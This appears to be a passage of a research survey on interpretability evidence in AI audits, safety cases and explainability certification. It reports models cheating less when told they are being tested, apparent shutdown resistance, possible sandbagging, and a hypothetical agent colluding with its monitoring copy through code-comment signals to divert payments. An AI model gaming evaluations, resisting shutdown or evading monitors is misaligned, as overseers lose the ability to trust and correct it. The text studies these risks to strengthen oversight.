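OpenAI researchers also used internal evidence to explain bad behaviour in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after further training on narrow sets of bad answers. Using a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after that training, they found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced similar behaviour, and suppressing it in the altered models reduced the behaviour. Like Marks and colleagues, they studied a fault that researchers had created on purpose, and the study was not an audit of a model awaiting release.

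In some tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a firm conclusion about the cause without examining the model's internals. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the model's reasoning and rewrote its instructions. The resistance disappeared when they made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, which pointed to confusion over the instructions rather than a drive to survive. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes detectors that read Gemini's activations to catch harmful use, and Google DeepMind has deployed such detectors in its products. They help to police users but don't explain why the model behaves as it does.

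### Self-assessment and independent audit

Anthropic's own staff carried out all of the company's white-box analyses described above. Outsiders did contribute, but in other ways:

| Subject | Work inside the company | Work by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Compared and suppressed features | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested the model |
| Mythos Preview | Monitored features, suppressed and strengthened patterns | Several groups, including government bodies, tested for major risks |
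| Risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models | Wrote the risk report | METR, an evaluation group, reviewed the argument and extra evidence |
| September 2026 incidents | Replayed runs and read activations | METR agreed to investigate |

These roles give outsiders different amounts of influence. The AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not unusually good at recognising tests when asked to, which helped persuade Anthropic that training had made the model's recognition of tests more prominent rather than more accurate. METR's review of the sabotage report and a separate review by an internal Anthropic team both agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk. Anthropic reports that both also raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. A reviewer in METR's position can reject a weak inference but may have to trust the measurements behind it.

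METR got wider access for the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic did not mention access to weights or activations when it announced the agreement. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of it, but only someone who can run the model and record its activations can check the figures of 11.6 and 19 per cent.

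The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, encourages outside evaluation but does not guarantee this kind of access. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, which can include its activations where appropriate. After release, companies should give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but this commitment does not require access to activations.

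The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through the company's interface or by further technical means, including source code. A government-backed team could then repeat an analysis like the one of Sonnet 4.5, if the Commission thought it worth the effort and could find people with the skills.

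*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine weights and activations, retrain the model to see what it is capable of, and consult the training data and internal documents. Because weights are valuable and easy to copy, the paper suggests that auditors could work on the company's premises or run their analyses through software that doesn't hand over the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels would show a buyer or regulator how much an auditor had relied on the company's own claims.

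### Objections to the newest system card

Outside reviewers can use published system cards alone to assess how well a company reports its results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent the cards were and how far readers could verify them, but did not evaluate the models.

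In simulated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

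*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common test awareness is. Its more serious objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audit would be far too optimistic if recognising a test made the model behave better in all of those transcripts, but the 43 per cent would hardly matter if it only made the model phrase its answers more carefully. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had at least tried to measure this effect. The 43 per cent figure also can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 7.6 per cent, which counted single turns and didn't require the awareness to be linked to any choice.

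Outsiders can estimate part of the effect with prompts alone. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Shortly after the release, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

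The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also measured the effect of telling the model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model working it out for itself. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the attempts without the extra line, in which case its rate of cheating when it suspects nothing would be higher than 34 per cent. To find out, someone would need the model's weights so that they could suppress that suspicion and run the task again.

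## Mechanistic findings in safety cases

An auditor can show that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the developer still has to decide whether to release it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) report that six industries in the UK use safety cases, and their paper *Safety Cases* adapts the method to advanced AI.

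### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement someone could dispute, such as "this model will not copy itself to an outside server". The evidence might be 500 failed attempts to get the model to copy itself. The argument has to show why those failures support the claim, for example that the testers tried hard enough and that the model wasn't pretending to be incapable. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these steps. The developer has to answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

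A claim as large as "this model is safe to release" has to be split into smaller ones. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, did this for scheming, their term for an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

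A developer can argue that any of these three probabilities is small. "The model isn't capable of scheming" addresses the first, and "our monitoring would stop it" addresses the third. Mechanistic findings could support a branch of the case about the second:

- Claim: the model will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing a hidden goal.
  - Smaller claim: the model has no hidden goal.
    - Evidence: a detector that reads the model's activations found no sign of one.

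The developer whose model refused every dangerous request in testing might want to use this branch, because a model with a hidden goal might also refuse during testing and wait for a better opportunity to pursue it.

### How much a silent detector proves

Getting from "we found no sign" to "there is no hidden goal" takes three premises:

1. A model with a hidden goal has an internal sign of it, such as an active feature.
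2. The detector would pick up that sign.
3. The detection rate that researchers measured on test models also holds for this model.

Even if all three hold, the conclusion is only probable. Suppose experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model like this one has a hidden goal. The detector catches 80 per cent of models that have one and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect:

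| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No hidden goal | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The detector is silent for 865 models, and 10 of them have a hidden goal. Its silence therefore lowers the probability from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. In general,

P(hidden goal, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the probability before the test, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

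If the true detection rate is only 20 per cent, the detector is silent for 40 of the 50 models with a hidden goal. The probability is then 40/895, or about 4.5 per cent, barely lower than before the test. The developer can't tell these situations apart, because the detector is silent in both.

The difference affects the rest of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the chance of a hidden goal is 1.2 per cent, the developer can meet that limit by showing that a model with such a goal would cause a catastrophe less than about 9 per cent of the time. If the chance is 4.5 per cent, the developer has to show that this would happen less than about 2 per cent of the time, so security and monitoring have to be roughly four times as effective at preventing catastrophe.

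The starting figure of 5 per cent is also a judgement. Someone who started at 20 per cent would still be at 5.3 per cent after the better detector flagged nothing.

### Does a hidden goal leave a sign?

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024), Anthropic's Roger Grosse described a safety case based on interpretability. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders to find features of high concern, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, and then watch for them while the model works. The case is convincing only if the model can't carry out sabotage without activating one of those features. Clymer and colleagues warn that a model might reason about a dangerous subject indirectly and so avoid setting off an alarm.

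Finding the features is also difficult. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that they must almost never be active in normal use, because under the sketch the company would withdraw the model if they activated more than a handful of times. But researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it, and they might have no such texts for the features that matter most.

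A goal can also be dormant during testing. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a scheming model might take only one in 10,000 of its good opportunities to misbehave. If it does so at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of misbehaving at least once in 1,000 tests. With a million opportunities after release, it would misbehave about 100 times. If the internal sign of the goal appears only when the model is about to misbehave, a detector used during those tests would probably have nothing to find.

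Suppose only half of all hidden goals leave a sign this detector can pick up. It flags 80 per cent of those goals and, by chance, 10 per cent of the others, so its overall detection rate is 45 per cent. If it flags nothing, there is still a 3.1 per cent chance of a hidden goal.

### Does the detector work on this model?

Researchers measure detection rates on models they have trained to misbehave, sometimes called model organisms. In a test described by Clymer and colleagues, evaluators train one model to insert malware into code in rare circumstances and another to always write harmless code. The developer has to identify the dangerous model from its internals, using only inputs for which the two behave identically. Grosse's sketch includes a similar contest, in which one team tries to build a misaligned model that another team's tools will fail to detect.

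Establishing a detection rate requires many test models. If a detector catches 16 out of 20 test models, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. The hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that detection is possible, but it used only one model, so it can't establish a rate.

Even a precise rate might not carry over to the model in the safety case. Researchers deliberately train a goal into a test model, whereas a real model might acquire one gradually over months of ordinary training and represent it differently. Grosse acknowledges in the sketch that test models may not resemble realistic cases. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of test as moderately strong at most, partly because it depends on the analogy between test models and real ones.

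Probes are simple detectors that researchers train on a model's activations. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gave the example of a probe for strategic deception that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda thinks a probe might do that well on a familiar model in a well-studied setting, but he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

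A model could also learn to evade the detector. Clymer and colleagues recommend training copies of the model to evade it and seeing whether they succeed, or checking whether the model has learned that researchers are reading its internals. Grosse's sketches also rule out training a model on the features that a safety case relies on, since that could teach it to hide those features while keeping the goal they indicate.

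With the same starting probability of 5 per cent and false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Situation | True detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rate holds | 80 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| The rate is at the low end of what 16 out of 20 supports | 56 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Half of hidden goals leave no readable sign | 45 per cent | 3.1 per cent |
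| The detector transfers badly to the new model | 20 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| The detector can't tell the two kinds of model apart | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |

### How researchers have rated this evidence

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated safety arguments on three scales. Practicality measures how soon a developer could make the argument. Maximum strength measures how much confidence the argument could ever give, and a "strong" argument could bring the risk below an acceptable level by itself. Scalability measures how well the argument would work for much more capable systems.

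| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability shows that the model isn't planning harm | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability shows that the model isn't faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Written reasoning shows that the model isn't faking good behaviour | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| The developer can identify dangerous test models | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
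| A formal proof shows that the model is safe | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The high ratings for interpretability reflect what it might offer in principle, because an ideal method would consider all of a model's computation. Clymer and colleagues thought the methods of the time gave only an unclear picture and could not rule out dangerous reasoning too fine-grained for them to detect. They rated written reasoning low on scalability because a more capable model might be able to plan something harmful without writing it down.

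Balesni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that November. They thought that a developer could not base a safety case mainly on the claim that a model has no bad goals, because researchers had little agreement on how to argue for it or whether a strong argument was possible. They thought evidence from a model's internals could support a case based mainly on the model's inability to cause harm or on measures to control it. Grosse wrote that none of his three sketches, one based on interpretability, one on control and one on what training rewards, "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

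Anthropic then tried to write a real safety case, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the 60-page report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* notes that the report used no white-box methods.

The later report on Claude Opus 4.6 did use interpretability, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. Three of its main claims correspond closely to the parts of the silent-detector calculation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed each of them:

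| Anthropic's claim | Part of the calculation | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained in the company's usual way is unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Starting probability | Agrees |
| The assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Silence | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Detection rate | Uncertain |

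METR accepted that Anthropic had found nothing but doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have recognised the scenarios as artificial, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that was discovered elsewhere. Anthropic also had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal.

METR still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have that evidence.

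### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have enough of either.

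In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months. For each piece of evidence, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the silent-detector example, the probability of silence is 90 per cent without a hidden goal and 20 per cent with one, so silence is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true. With the poor detector, silence is only 1.1 times as likely.

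The reviewers decided against publishing figures like these for Gemini because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They rated the evidence in words instead. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly at the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in real use.

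The reviewers also challenged the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The incident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage, and a model that writes code might be in a position to make such a change. Because the incident was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur could have got the same update approved.

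The reviewers' most relevant objection is that Google DeepMind tested Gemini's behaviour but made a claim about the absence of dangerous capabilities inside the model. Gemini might have deliberately underperformed, and the company had not ruled this out. They concluded that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

White-box evidence might fill this gap, but a detector with an unknown detection rate would raise a similar problem. A developer would have to show that its detector could find a hidden capability, just as it would have to show that its behavioural tests could elicit one.

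The reviewers were unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They praised the company for publishing it and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Some of them have since warned, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), that when AI helps write a safety case, its coherence may no longer show that anyone understands the system.

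### Nanda's argument about deception

In May 2025, Nanda argued against the view, which he had once held, that interpretability is the way to make sure an advanced AI isn't deceiving anyone. Many people hold this view because a deceptive AI could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but would probably find it much harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda thinks they hold tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability, even though interpretability has equally deep problems.

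Some of these problems are technical, such as superposition and the errors in sparse autoencoders. Another is the difficulty of proving that a model has no circuit for deception, since nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be sure they hadn't missed one.

A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this by running only the part they understood, which would exclude any deception in the rest. Another commenter replied that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small piece of a model it addressed.

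Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach, including behavioural tests, can achieve this for superintelligent systems. He is less pessimistic about the powerful systems that come before them, and he admits that a change in how developers train models, or a huge amount of research by AI systems, could prove him wrong.

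He still thinks interpretability is worth using because it can add "a valuable source of de-correlated signal". Suppose a developer who uses the 80 per cent detector adds a second detector that reads the model's written reasoning. The second also has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the two err independently. Both raise no alarm for 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 of the models with a hidden goal and for 950 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 769.5 of the others. When neither raises an alarm, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.3 per cent.

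Even an independent second detector that catches only 20 per cent would lower it slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent. But if the second detector misses exactly the same hidden goals as the first, it adds nothing. Adding a detector also produces more false alarms. With two independent detectors, at least one goes off for 19 per cent of harmless models.

Independence is hard to establish. If researchers test both detectors on the same artificial models, both could fail on a real model for the same reason. Bowman found that the usual plan for a safety case, with separate pillars for capability, alignment and control, did not work well for current models. The parts of a case can also depend on one another. For example, monitoring is less reassuring if the model can recognise and avoid it.

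Balesni and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which reading a model's internals makes monitoring more reliable. An AI agent prepares training data for other models and could secretly alter the data so that payments go to an account the agent controls. A second copy of the same model checks the agent's work, but the two can collude by signalling through patterns in code comments. The developer adds probes that read the agent's activations. The collusion doesn't directly affect the probes, so the probes and the second copy together catch harmful actions more reliably than the second copy alone.

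When two models behave identically in every available test, more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them, so even a mediocre white-box detector could be useful. But Nanda preferred monitoring written reasoning as an easier first step. That advice is less persuasive than it was in 2025 because leading models can now do more reasoning without writing it down.

A developer also needs to decide what to do when a detector goes off. In the example with one good detector, 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 30 per cent chance of a hidden goal. That would be a good reason to delay a release and investigate, but a company that wanted to go ahead could point out that the alarm was probably false. One commenter on Nanda's post also doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model was deceptive.

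### Proving a bound from the mechanism

Mathematical proof is a stricter alternative to a detector. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a short list. They then used their understanding of how these networks worked to prove a lower bound on the networks' accuracy.

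The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. If each number can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers and 64¹⁰ (more than a billion billion) of ten.

The network's attention head attends most to the largest number in the list and copies it to the output. A proof can use this mechanism to avoid running every list one by one. For each possible largest number, it calculates the most that the other numbers could interfere with the copying. If the network would still output the largest number, it is right for every list covered by that case.

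If the researchers misunderstand the mechanism but their calculations are correct, the guarantee will be weak but still true. For example, if the head draws on the largest number less strongly than they thought, their proof has to allow for a worse worst case. They might then be able to prove only that the network is right at least 40 per cent of the time, even if it is nearly always right. An assessor could therefore check the proof without trusting the researchers' interpretation.

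Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore measure how good an explanation is by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models is the part of the computation that fits no known pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can move the score of the right answer up or down by 0.01. If they are random and independent, they largely cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.1. A proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, a total shift of 1.0. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always choose it, but the proof can't guarantee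 this. Each further layer adds more leftover effects and can magnify those from earlier layers, so the guarantee soon becomes useless.

A proof also requires an exact definition of the property to be proved, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "has no hidden goal." Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property that, if proved, would show a model to be trustworthy. For now, a proof could at most support a narrow claim within a larger safety case.

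### Explainability in a medical safety case

Conventional machine learning systems are usually narrower, and explanations can support their safety cases more easily. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes an example from 1990s research on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the data because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

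Doctors could see that the rule linking asthma to lower risk was dangerous as soon as they read it. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed. An attribution could have helped by showing whether asthma lowered the network's predicted risk, and the doctors did not need to know which units were responsible.

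*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) sets out where such explanations fit in a safety case, using the example of a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator. It concludes that explanations can provide valuable evidence but can't establish safety by themselves.

A developer of such a system might use explanations at two stages. Before the system goes into use, doctors could check whether the most influential measurements make medical sense. At the bedside, a doctor might see that the advice depended heavily on an oxygen reading, notice that the sensor had slipped, and ignore the advice. The central claim, that the system gives good advice, would still need evidence from patient trials. As Barrett and colleagues point out, makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft also can't rely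 on product testing alone. They have to show that they developed the product properly and will deal with problems that appear later.

The ventilator system gives one kind of advice based on a known set of measurements, and a doctor can compare that advice with the patient's condition. Its safety case doesn't have to establish whether the system has a goal of its own. The developer of a frontier model can't list everything people will ask the model to do and may not be able to check all of its work, so the developer has more reason to want evidence about the model's computation.

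A plausible explanation may also lead a doctor to accept bad advice that she would otherwise have questioned. The developer therefore has to test doctors using the system with and without explanations, and count how many of the system's mistakes they catch in each case.

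## When "certified as explainable" is read as "understood"

A doctor at the bedside can at least compare a system's explanation with the patient. People who buy an AI system, or who receive its decisions, often see much less, perhaps only a certificate or a logo, and have to work out for themselves what it implies. It is easy to reason as follows:

1. The system meets an explainability requirement.
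2. People therefore know the reasons for its outputs.
3. They therefore understand its reasoning.
4. They can therefore predict what it will do in new situations.

None of the last three statements follows from the one before it. A bank that accepted all four might buy a credit model without testing it on its own customers.

### Where each step fails

TS 6254's definition of explainability doesn't require explanations to be true. Someone who reads "certified as explainable" as "understood" is assuming that the requirement tests whether they are.

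Some doubt remains even if the requirement demands true explanations, because assessors can check only a sample. Suppose an assessor picks 50 of a bank's refusal letters at random, checks them against the model and finds them all correct. If 5.8 per cent of the bank's letters were false, a sample of 50 would contain no false ones about one time in 20 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the assessor can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At a bank that refuses 20,000 people a year, that rate would mean 1,160 false letters a year.

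The next step, from the reasons in the letters to the model's reasoning, can fail even if every letter is true. Suppose each refused applicant's letter correctly says that she had too much debt. The model might refuse anyone who owes more than €30,000, or anyone who owes more than 40 per cent of her annual income. If all the applicants in the assessor's sample earned about €75,000, the two rules would give the same decisions, since 40 per cent of €75,000 is €30,000. But the first rule would refuse an applicant who earns €150,000 and owes €40,000, while the second would approve her.

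The undated commentary *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss* warns that companies using another firm's model over the internet may overestimate how much of it they can explain. It gives no data on how often this happens.

Suppose researchers look inside the network and establish that it uses the second rule. The bank can then predict what will happen to the applicant with €40,000 of debt. But the researchers tested the rule on people with ordinary incomes. The rule would refuse a student with no income and €50 of debt, because €50 is more than 40 per cent of zero, and the network may not follow the rule in such a case. The last step, from understanding to prediction, holds only for inputs similar to the ones the researchers tried.

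A circuit can also move when the inputs change. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits in two families of language model on different sets of facts. The circuits stayed in the same place in Qwen2.5 models, whose attention heads share some of their weights, but shifted substantially in Pythia models, whose heads don't. The study covered only three types of circuit, but it supports checking that a circuit is stable under the conditions in which people will use the model.

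### What existing schemes certify

The inference can also go wrong before it starts, if the certificate is about something else. Three well-known schemes differ in what they examine:

| Scheme | What it examines | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certificate for its management system |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product or service, against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | A certificate and a mark |
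| AI Verify (Singapore) | A system, through technical tests and questions about the company's processes | A report, with no overall pass or fail |

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, auditors check things like whether it has an AI policy, assesses the impact of its systems and corrects problems it finds. The standard lists transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation might adopt. A certified company could have an excellent procedure for deciding how much explanation each product needs and still sell a model that nobody can explain.

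IEEE CertifAIEd examines products more directly. Its transparency criteria concern the values built into a design and how openly the developer discloses its choices. A developer can disclose every choice without knowing what its network has learned. IEEE also certifies professionals under the same name, so "CertifAIEd" on a company's website might refer to an employee.

AI Verify comes closest to testing explainability. Singapore's government launched it in 2022 and released the software for anyone to use in 2023. Explainability is one of its 11 principles, and the software can calculate Shapley values to show which inputs influenced a model. But AI Verify sets no minimum level of explainability, and a company can run the tests on its own system.

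None of the three certifies that a model is explainable in the sense of TS 6254, which sets no test that a certifier could use. The AI Act's requirements come closer, but Dhaini and colleagues point out that the Act gives little technical guidance on how to implement explainability.

Readers therefore often put together the phrase "certified as explainable" themselves. A supplier might advertise "explainable credit scores from an ISO/IEC 42001-certified company". Both claims could be true, but a hurried buyer might conclude that an auditor had checked the explanations.

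### A circuit analysis that prints "COMPLIANT"

Glassbox, a free software tool, automates most of the inference. It analyses a circuit and drafts the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Ajay Pravin Mahale developed it as a master's project in Germany and later published the study of 15,840 ways to analyse GPT-2 small.

The user supplies a prompt, a right answer and a wrong answer. The software looks for the attention heads that make the model favour the right answer, then calculates two scores. Sufficiency, S, estimates how much of that preference the circuit produces by itself. Comprehensiveness, C, measures how much of the preference disappears when the software disables the circuit. The grade depends mainly on a combination of the two:

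F1 = 2SC / (S + C).

For the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small scores 0.80 for sufficiency and 0.37 for comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is low probably because the model's backup heads take over. The F1 formula gives 0.51, although the project lists 0.49. In version 3.6.0, an A required an F1 above 0.70, a B above 0.50 and a C above 0.30, and each grade also had minimums for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The project's benchmark table lists the circuit's grade as C.

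The project's website, Glassbox's *The compliance layer for production AI*, displays the same sentence with an F1 of 0.89 and the words "Grade A · Compliant". A circuit with a comprehensiveness of 0.37 can't have an F1 above 0.54, even with perfect sufficiency. The display may be a mock-up, but visitors can't tell whether it is.

Another benchmark uses the prompt "The loan applicant has a credit score of 620. The bank decision is", with "approved" as the right answer. GPT-2 small gets an F1 of 0.61 and a B. The grade indicates that 14 attention heads account for much of the model's preference for "approved" after this one prompt. It doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan, or what the model would do with a credit score of 520. Glassbox version 4.2.6 requires an F1 of at least 0.65 for a B, so the same result from the same model should now earn a C, although the benchmark table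 still lists a B.

The software's claims get stronger as it turns its scores into words. In one sample, a plain-English summary says that an F1 of 0.73 "Meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold". Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. The F1 score also doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because a circuit could score well by accounting for most of a model's preference for a wrong answer.

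A second sample, for an invented bank's credit-scoring model, has an overall status of "COMPLIANT". Its pass rate is 0.875, and its list of covered sections omits section 5, which in Annex IV is the description of the risk management system.

The project's legal notice disclaims nearly all of this. It states that no EU regulator has endorsed the thresholds, that each grade rests on a single prompt, and that qualified people must review the documents before anyone uses them. The project also says the grades are not pass/fail criteria for compliance, yet it supplies a tool that can block a software release if the grade falls below B. A manager who receives only the finished report might never read the notice.

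To Mahale's credit, later versions of Glassbox include checks that block analyses of fewer than 20 prompts and test whether a circuit holds up on prompts the analyst hasn't used, although the basic command still accepts one prompt. Mahale's later study tested a different software library and did not mention Glassbox, but its conclusion that circuit evidence is too unstable to file applies to any tool of this kind. A filing that can't state how many defensible analyses agree with it "has not been audited."

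### How people respond to explanations and labels

People overestimate how well they understand everyday things, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, they asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how some of these devices worked. Afterwards the students gave themselves lower ratings. The drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films.

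Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave people without technical training Shapley values for individual predictions and let them work out how the model behaved in general. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. In both groups, people thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them, but an applicant who receives one clear letter never takes such a test.

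Expertise offers limited protection against misreading explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

Even a correct understanding of a model may not help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's full formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it badly mispriced an unusual flat, apparently because they were overloaded with information. This is evidence against the last step of the inference, from knowing how a model calculates its output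 to being able to judge whether that output makes sense.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In "How Do I Fool You?", Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then showed different explanations of the model to people who knew the bail system. Some explanations accurately predicted the model's decisions from correlated facts, such as a defendant's postcode, but left out race and gender. People who saw these were much more willing to trust the model than people whose explanations mentioned race and gender. An assessor who checked only whether explanations predicted the model's decisions would have approved these misleading explanations.

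Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve their accuracy.

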